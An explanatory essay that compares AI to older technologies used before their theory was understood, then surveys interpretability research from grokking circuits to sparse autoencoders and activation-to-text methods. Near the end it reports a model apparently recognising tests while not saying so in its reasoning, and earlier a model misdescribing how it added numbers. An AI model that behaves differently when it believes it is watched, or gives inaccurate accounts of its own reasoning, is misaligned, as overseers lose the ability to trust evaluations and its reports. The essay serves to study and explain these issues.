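Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and some of the patterns they inspected seemed to follow sentence structure. However, attention weights show only which tokens a layer drew on. Researchers have to trace circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step, to find out what information the layer took from those tokens and what later layers did with it.

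## Flight, steam and other machines that came before their theory

In his essay comparing building a language model to growing a plant, Amodei writes that people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Engineers and doctors have often used things they could not explain, sometimes for more than a century. But they usually lacked a different kind of explanation from the one AI developers lack.

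### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built a steam engine near Birmingham in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which pulled up a pump rod at the other end of a pivoted beam.

Newcomen had no theory of heat, but he had the science of air pressure. This science began with Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal, and Ferguson considers it indispensable to the engine in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* (1963). It was enough to estimate the engine's pull. The piston was 21 inches across, with an area of 346 square inches. Half an atmosphere presses on each square inch with about 7.35 pounds, so the total force was about 2,500 pounds. But nobody could calculate the minimum amount of coal such an engine might need.

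Engineers cut the coal use of Newcomen's steam engine before there was a theory of how it worked. John Smeaton measured how engines performed with different proportions and settings. One he built in 1775 burned roughly 60% as much coal as the engines before it while producing more power, according to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021). James Watt saw that the design wasted steam by cooling and reheating the cylinder on every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot.

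Other attempts went wrong in ways that a theory would have prevented. In the early 1800s Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer, passed steam through two cylinders in turn to get more work out of it. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere. Boyle's law, known since the 1660s, gives about 2.4 times at a constant temperature. Woolf made his first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed he searched the pistons for a leak that did not exist, as *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) recounts. Builders also insulated their cylinders only occasionally, although Watt had recommended it in 1769. Many of them thought that steam pushed a piston much as water pushes a wheel, which gave them no reason to keep the cylinder as hot as possible.

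The French military engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824) that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance". He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold body to a hot one. If another engine got more work from the same flow of heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine in reverse and return all the heat to the furnace. Together, the two engines could then produce work forever without using up any heat. Carnot thought this impossible, so he concluded that no engine could get more work from the heat than the ideal one, whether it ran on steam, air or alcohol vapour. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains, the work an ideal engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures.

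Carnot believed that heat was a fluid and that an engine did not use it up. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, drawing on James Joule's experiments, corrected this. Some of the heat turns into work, and there is a limit on how much:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), an engine can turn at most 16% of its heat into work. Steam at a pressure of 160 pounds per square inch is at about 185 °C, which raises the limit to 32%. Engineers now knew to aim for hotter steam and less escaping heat.

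John Elder, a Glasgow engine builder, learned the new science of thermodynamics through the circle around the engineering professor Macquorn Rankine. He returned to the two-cylinder design and surrounded the cylinders with hot steam, probably on Rankine's advice. His ship *Valparaiso* used 25% less coal than a similar ship with single-cylinder engines. By about 1890 the best marine engines needed 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, compared with five for a typical ocean steamer of the 1860s. Theory deserves only part of the credit, since high pressures also required stronger boilers and regulators willing to allow them. Crawford (2018) concludes that engineers needed thermodynamics to optimise the steam engine but not to invent it. Smeaton's and Watt's savings suggest that engineers could also do a good deal of the optimising without it.

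### Flight

When Wilbur Wright began studying flight in 1899, he found that equations for lift already existed, as NASA describes. In the units of the time, the main one was:

lift = k × area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here k is the force of the air on a flat plate of one square foot moving at one mile per hour, and the lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of k was 0.005, which came from Smeaton's work on windmills. A wing of 300 square feet with a lift coefficient of 0.5, moving at 20 miles per hour, should therefore lift 300 pounds.

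Wilbur and his brother Orville built a glider in 1901 that produced only a third of the lift they had predicted. They worked out that k was closer to 0.0033, which reduces the 300 pounds to 198. That explained part of the shortfall, and they suspected that the lift coefficients they had taken from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal explained the rest. So they built a wind tunnel, and from September to December 1901 they tested between 100 and 200 small steel wings. They studied about 30 of these in detail, changing one feature at a time. Lilienthal's tables turned out to be largely right, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, but the Wrights had applied them to a wing of a different shape from his.

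The Wright brothers now had the best data on wings in the world. They used it to design a successful glider in 1902 and the propellers of the powered aircraft that flew on 17 December 1903. The first flight that day lasted 12 seconds, and the fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

The Wrights could look up how much lift a wing would give, but their tables did not explain why air moving horizontally should push a wing upwards. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, had proposed an answer in the 1890s, as Flying magazine notes, and Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia turned the idea into mathematics in 1902 and 1906. They treated the flow past a wing as a straight stream with a circular motion added to it. Above the wing the two motions point the same way, so the air is faster and its pressure lower. Below, they oppose each other. For a long wing, the lift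 on each metre is:

lift = ρVΓ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, and Γ, the circulation, measures the strength of the circular part of the flow. With a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 15 metres per second and a circulation of 5 square metres per second, each metre of wing produces 90 newtons of lift, enough to hold up about nine kilograms. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, which helped explain why the flow sometimes breaks away and the wing loses its lift. By 1918 he had extended the theory of lift to wings of finite length.

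By the First World War the aeroplane was an established technology, but how a wing generates lift was still a deep scientific problem, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. German researchers widely accepted the circulation theory of lift, while the British took a more empirical approach.

The Wrights also had no account of how birds fly. They borrowed one important idea from birds, that twisting the wings could keep an aircraft level. But in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* Wilbur wrote that a bird has learned to balance so well that its skill "is not apparent to our sight". In a quotation collected in *Orville Wright*, Orville later compared learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because people notice the important details only once they know the trick. He had watched buzzards closely enough to see that they gained height on rising warm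 air. However, in a letter reproduced in the Shapell Manuscript Foundation's *The Wright Brothers*, he supposed that the birds made the air rise by working together to open a hole in the colder air above, when in fact warm air rises on its own.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors knew that it relieved pain and fever, and chemists knew its structure, but nobody knew how it worked. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops tissues from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. This explained some of the drug's side effects, because prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining. Biochemists then found that aspirin attaches part of itself to the enzyme that starts prostaglandin production and disables it. A small daily dose makes blood less likely to clot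 because platelets, the fragments in blood that form clots, can't replace the disabled enzyme.

Anaesthesia has taken longer to explain. William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston in 1846, and surgeons quickly adopted it. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. For decades this suggested that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Since the 1980s most of the evidence has pointed to proteins instead, and researchers have identified several that particular anaesthetics act on. They still can't fully explain how these effects add up to a loss of consciousness, which isn't surprising given how little anyone knows about how brains produce consciousness.

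### When theory came first

A list made up only of steam engines, aeroplanes and drugs would be misleading, because in other cases people needed the theory first.

Nobody would have invented the nuclear reactor by tinkering with furnaces, without first understanding fission, the splitting of atoms. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the fission of uranium in early 1939, soon after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found chemical evidence of it. Each split atom releases two or three neutrons, and if on average more than one of them splits another atom, the reaction grows. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago knew that they had to slow the neutrons down and chose graphite to do it. They measured smaller piles of uranium and graphite to estimate how large a working pile had to be. On 2 December 1942 their pile sustained a reaction when it was close to the predicted size.

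The transistor also depended on physics its inventors already knew, though less directly. In 1931 Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to explain how semiconductors conduct electricity and why small amounts of impurity matter so much. At Bell Labs, William Shockley used this kind of theory to design an amplifier, which failed. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the effect. While investigating this in December 1947, he and Walter Brattain made a different device that worked, though the team did not immediately agree on how it worked. Weeks later Shockley designed another type of transistor on paper, and his colleagues built a working one in 1950.

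| Technology | First working version | Main explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether anaesthesia | 1846 | Still incomplete | 180 years so far |
| Steam engine | 1712 | About 1850 | About 138 years |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971 | 72 years |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | 1906 to 1918 | 3 to 15 years |
| Fission reactor | 1942 | 1939 | Theory first, by 3 years |
| Transistor | 1947 | 1931 | Theory first, by 16 years |

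The gaps depend on what counts as the explanation. If air pressure, which Torricelli demonstrated in 1643, explains the steam engine, then the theory came 69 years before the machine, and the steam engine moves to the bottom of the table. Kutta's first paper on lift came out a year before the Wrights flew, although they didn't use it. Six hand-picked cases also can't show how often the machine comes before the theory or the theory before the machine.

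### The alchemy dispute

Machine learning researchers argued about these precedents in December 2017, at the conference now called NeurIPS. Ali Rahimi, accepting a prize with Ben Recht for a ten-year-old paper, said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that people understood poorly. Its author often says the same about cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory.

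Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong, as Synced (2017) reported. His post, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, argues that inventions have "almost always preceded" the theory behind them, and lists the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. LeCun compared attacking the field for lacking a theory to criticising Watt for not being Carnot. He thought theorists prefer simple problems and take on a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for the years in which researchers neglected neural networks because they could not prove that training would succeed.

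Theory has sometimes come first, so "almost always" is too strong. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had produced them on purpose, and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) partly supports LeCun's view, arguing that knowledge can flow "uphill" from practice to theory. It cites thermodynamics and the centuries of shipbuilding before anyone had equations for moving fluids. But it also cites satellite navigation as a case where practice depended on theory, because the system would drift by about seven miles a day without Einstein's theory of gravity.

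LeCun's point about neglected networks is stronger, because waiting for a theory did hold the field back. But Rahimi had not asked anyone to wait. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said that the problem was more about teaching than theory, and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that people could share what they had learned. Both men were talking mainly about how to train networks, so researchers could settle the whole disagreement and still not know what procedure a trained network uses to translate a sentence.

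### Why evolved designs are hard to copy and easy to replace

An aeroplane is simpler than a bird, and biologists were still working out how birds fly long after aeroplanes were carrying passengers. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that people should expect anything evolution has produced to be more complicated and harder to understand than a machine that does the same job. By this argument, human brains would look as complicated as they do even if a simple network ten times their size could do everything a person does.

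He gave several reasons. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so evolution favours clever ways of doing more with fewer neurons. Animals might die before they finished learning if it took ten times as long, which makes inborn instincts useful. Evolution tests millions of individuals in every generation anyway, so it can find elaborate designs with little extra effort. And much of a brain's complexity may serve to make an animal want food and offspring, and have little to do with intelligence. Engineers face none of these pressures, and an aeroplane can burn far more energy than a bird and still be useful.

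Kokotajlo also thought that brute force could make up for missing insight. He and an assistant collected figures on engines and found that powered flight arrived about when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. In his view, the Wrights' cleverness determined who flew first but not which decade it happened in.

The aircraft that Samuel Langley tested that same year complicates this. Its engine weighed around 200 pounds, about as much as the Wrights', but produced about 52 horsepower to their 12. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac nine days before theirs flew, partly because its structure was weak, and it had no proper means of keeping its balance. A good engine was necessary, and Kokotajlo may be right about the decade, but somebody still had to work out how to control the aircraft. He called the case weak evidence and had not checked whether flight was typical, but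 his main argument doesn't depend on it. The brain's complexity is still a poor reason to think that machines must be equally complex, though that leaves open whether any particular simple design will work.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, had made a related argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. Byrnes argued that an engineer needs to know only what a brain circuit usefully does, which may be simple even if the way the circuit does it is hopelessly complicated.

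Byrnes's biological example was the stomatogastric ganglion, the roughly 30 neurons that set the rhythm of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Biologists have its wiring diagram and understand it in outline, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain what even small parts of it do, and the same neuron can behave quite differently in different animals. Byrnes said he could write code to produce a rhythm in one line. He relied on a history of neuroscience that he had not checked, but a 2004 study by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder supports him. They simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, and hundreds of thousands of very different combinations of settings produced a realistic rhythm.

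His other example was a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex designed in 1996, using simulated evolution, to tell a low tone from a high one. A program tried out random wirings on a chip that software could rewire, kept the ones that did best, and mixed and altered them over thousands of generations. An engineer could do the same job with a clock and a counter, and explain the design in a minute. The evolved circuit used 37 components and had no clock to time the signals, which an engineer would normally consider essential. Some of the components had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them, perhaps because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electric fields. The same design also behaved differently on another chip of the same model.

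These examples make it plausible that brains contain mechanisms nobody will ever fully trace. They are weaker evidence that such mechanisms are easy to replace. A line of code can produce a rhythm, but a lobster's circuit also has to keep working as the sea gets colder and adjust to what the animal has eaten. Thompson's circuit also had a known purpose, because he had chosen its task. Byrnes even suggested that the main principles of human intelligence would be easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons. A reader objected that he was using "principles" to mean algorithms in the human case and molecular details in the worm's. Byrnes clarified that he meant explaining a known set of abilities rather than everything a nervous system does for survival.

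With language models, people have since built systems that hold conversations without first understanding the brain, as Byrnes thought they would. But he expected them to do it by finding an understandable account of what the brain's learning machinery does and turning that into code. Instead, they wrote a short training program that produced billions of weights. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that much of what a mind knows has no short summary, the useful part of a brain's behaviour isn't always simple either.

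### Where the comparison with steam fails

According to Ferguson, people watching Newcomen's engine could follow its cycle as soon as somebody explained it. Every valve was visible, and someone had put it there for a purpose. Engineers had no general law about heat until about 1850, but in Marr's terms, they knew the procedure and the hardware and had a fair idea of the task.

AI developers have something closer to a general law. Scaling laws let them predict how loss will fall as models get larger, much as Smeaton could predict an engine's performance from his measurements. But nobody gave each weight a purpose, as somebody did for each valve in Newcomen's engine. A theory like Carnot's might explain why the loss falls as it does without explaining how any particular model does multiplication. One formula also covers every heat engine, whereas a language model may use thousands of different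 procedures, and somebody would have to work out each one.

Aspirin is a better comparison, because its effects also depended on a mechanism that nobody had designed. But aspirin acts largely through one kind of enzyme, so a single discovery explained much of how it works.

The closest precedent is probably breeding. For thousands of years farmers have bred from the dogs that herd sheep well, without knowing about genes or how a dog's brain lets it control a flock. Training a network is similar because it also rewards performance without specifying the mechanism that produces it. Amodei partly concedes the point in a footnote, which lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain as things people understand in principle but not in detail. Those examples aren't technologies, but a sheepdog arguably is one, and Adrian Thompson's circuit certainly was.

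So Amodei's claim is wrong if it means that people have never before made something useful whose inner workings they could not explain. It is more defensible as a claim about degree. A breeder slowly changes an animal that can already see, run and learn, while AI companies start with random numbers and within months have a system that can write software and prove theorems.

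## How much of artificial networks has been reverse engineered

Researchers can write down almost the whole procedure that some very small networks use. In the large models that write software and prove theorems, researchers can describe many internal parts and a few individual calculations, but nobody can trace the whole computation behind a typical answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

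Published figures for how much of a network has been reverse engineered measure different things. One study may count the units researchers have labelled, while another measures how much of a layer's activity a list of features can reconstruct. Neither figure measures how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain, so it matters how researchers checked each explanation.

### Addition on a circle

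The best-understood case is a network that does addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with fewer than 250,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those sums but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

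The network turns each number into angles. At a frequency of k, the number a becomes k × a/113 turns of a circle. If k is 14, 60 becomes 840/113 turns, which is seven full turns and another 156.1°, and 70 becomes eight full turns and another 242.1°. These two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position on the circle as 38.2°. That is also the angle for 17, the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113.

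The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it can't simply add the two. It uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 60 and 70 this gives (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine. The attention step and the neurons approximate these multiplications.

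The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1, but a wrong one can come very close. At a frequency of 14, the angle for 25 is only 3.2° away from the angle for 17, so it scores 0.998. The network gets round this by adding the scores from five frequencies, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is usually far off at another:

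| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The table counts all five frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives some of them more weight than others.

A formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The explanation is less complete for single neurons. A formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fit the other 79 less well.

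A good fit can mislead, as it did with the transistors that seemed tuned to the brightness of a video game. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested the procedure by ablation, which means silencing parts of the network to see what changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%. When the team replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Jonas and Kording had disabled transistors to find out what they did, whereas Nanda's team had already written down a procedure and could use it to predict the effect of each removal.

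Nanda and colleagues also tracked the five frequencies through training. They found that the network had built most of its adding circuit between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while it was still failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Signs of the improvement were therefore visible inside the network thousands of passes early. But the team knew which frequencies to track only because they had studied the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would happen.

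### Other settings and other sums

Later work showed that networks can learn modular addition in several ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for Nanda's task, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add without using the trigonometric identities. An explanation of one trained network therefore may not hold for another that gives the same answers.

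Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much messier at first. When researchers analysed it in the same way as addition, they found activity at every frequency, which suggested that the network used a less understandable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis and finds that the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Here 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers were arranged by their exponents, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network's neurons fell into neat groups.

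This is encouraging, because a network that looks tangled may only need a better method of analysis. However, researchers could use number theory to decide which method to try here, and no such theory exists for writing a letter or fixing a program.

### A circuit in GPT-2

In 2022 Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and their colleagues explained one small behaviour of a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer, and 26 of them produce most of this behaviour. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. When the team replaced the activity of all the other heads with its average, the model kept about 87% of its preference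 for Mary over John.

The circuit also predicted an error that nobody had reported before. If the heads suppress repeated names, mentioning Mary, the right answer, an extra time should make the model less likely to output her name. In such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability almost a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. But the circuit covers only one type of sentence, and theorists have found limits on how efficient a search for such circuits can be.

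### Superposition

Single neurons in language models were harder to explain. In 2023 an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started the project. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

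The leading explanation has been superposition, the storage of more features than there are units. Suppose a layer has two units but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the activity of the first unit, then the second. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's current activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

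| Features present | Activity of the two units | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If the later layer turns negative readings into zero, it detects A perfectly when only A is present. When A and B are both present, it detects each at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and it detects nothing. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Many features of text rarely do. For example, a passage in Hebrew seldom also contains a DNA sequence. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks learn such arrangements when their features are rare enough.

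Someone who recorded only the first unit would find that its activation rises for A and falls equally for B and C, and might conclude that it has no clear function. According to the theory, it makes more sense to describe the network in terms of the three directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It takes a layer's activity, turns it into a much longer list of features that are nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training lowers two costs at once:

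cost = (rebuilding error) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. In the example above, it could rebuild (1, 0) exactly by using A at a strength of 1, or A at a strength of 2 with B and C at 1 each. Training favours the first because its total strength is 1 rather than 4.

The same preference for low total strength can also make the autoencoder list a feature that the original network doesn't have. Activity of (0.5, 0.87) means that A and B are both present, at a total strength of 2. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth feature, it can point that feature at (0.5, 0.87) and represent the same activity at a strength of only 1. So if A and B often occur together, it may list "A and B" as a separate feature. The list therefore depends partly on how many features the autoencoder has room for. Barez and colleagues describe other problems,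 such as features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers.

In 2023 Anthropic used this method on one layer of a small transformer. It split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a person rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The next year the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects, which showed that the feature influenced its output.

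Amodei writes that researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, they had found at most about 3%. The real share was probably smaller. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but around 65% of them never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The autoencoders also covered only one layer, in the middle of the model, and accounted for only about two-thirds of the variation in that layer's activity. The estimate of a billion is itself uncertain, since there is no agreed way to count concepts.

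### Tracing circuits in Claude

A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tried to trace the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a replacement for part of the model that used features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

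When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main paths. One estimates that the total is in the low nineties. The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 and leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. So at least for this sum, the model neither recalls a memorised answer nor uses the method it describes.

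The team tested such graphs by changing features in the original model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active between the question and the answer, "Austin". Swapping them for features from a prompt about California changed the answer to "Sacramento". *J-Space* (2026), an article about Anthropic's later work, lists other calculations that the earlier study traced, including those for planning poetry and handling several languages.

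The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. Even those explanations have gaps. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. They include only active features, which makes it hard to see why something did not happen. Whatever the replacement fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. In a smaller model, a replacement of this type predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Following a single graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

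### Probes and sparser networks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders worked less well than a much simpler tool for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The simpler tool, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of a layer's activity fitted to labelled examples. It detected harmful requests almost perfectly, including kinds that were not among its examples. Probes built from the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on these new kinds, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

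This was damaging because the features were supposed to be the concepts the model uses, and harmful intent is a concept a safety team would want to find. The features can still be useful, because a list of them might reveal something unexpected, whereas a probe can detect only what somebody has already thought to look for and needs labelled examples.

OpenAI tried to make networks easier to read by forcing nearly all their weights to zero during training. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the resulting transformers, in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. One of these networks had to close a quotation in a Python program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit records whether the opening mark was single or double, uses attention to find that mark, and copies its type. The network still did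 the task when the researchers removed everything outside this circuit, and failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

That is nearly as complete an explanation as the one for modular addition, and the network learned from real computer code. But for a network of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes the network less capable as well as making its circuits simpler. The researchers estimated that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of equal ability. No company could afford to build a leading model this way. OpenAI has also explained only simple behaviours so far, so it is unclear whether the circuits for harder ones would be small enough to follow.

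### Can researchers read single neurons after all?

In his essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. He helped find the original example of superposition in an image network, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination back out, and he knows of no second example. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

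Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one and added related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he split each neuron's activity into two halves, strong positive and strong negative. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job.

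In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team, which includes Cammarata, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on every pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. By the 2020 scaling law, having a third fewer weights would raise a model's loss by roughly as much, so the weak activity matters, but much less than its share of the total would suggest.

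AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each one. From these descriptions, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, a neuron was silenced and its strong activity was replaced with activity simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to, since they predicted the effect of text that was new to the model.

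Several experts were not convinced that this changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the original essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thought it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to *Media Monitor*. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters welcomed the results but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

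Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because researchers can know what almost every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons combine to write a program. Similarly, someone could label every transistor in the 6502 chip and still not know how Donkey Kong works. The Goodfire results do weaken one reason for pessimism, the claim that researchers must untangle a network before they can study it. Cammarata accepts that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

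### Turning activity into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 translate a model's internal activity into words without listing the model's parts in detail. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes the first, which uses three copies of the same language model. Researchers take the activity at some point in the first copy, the second copy writes a description of it, and the third copy has to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original, which favors more informative descriptions.

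The company used the method to look for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test. The descriptions contained such signs for 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The signs also appeared in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. They appeared in under 1% of ordinary conversations, which suggests that the method does not find them indiscriminately.

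Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that a description is true, though. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket when the text mentioned no jacket. Researchers can catch that mistake by reading the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. The second copy might also detect from the activity that the text resembles a test, even if the first copy didn't use that information. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them in other ways. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each piece of activity it describes.

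Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from July, presents a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. Suppose researchers nudge the activity in a middle layer slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely and others less likely, both immediately and later in the text. The lens averages these effects over a thousand prompts and stores them in a single table of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out some rescaling, the scores for all the words are then:

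word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the layer's current activity, and U is the model's final step, which turns activity into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those this activity tends to make the model produce at some point, even if none appears in the present answer.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the model's layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer became "6". In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China", and the same replacement changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

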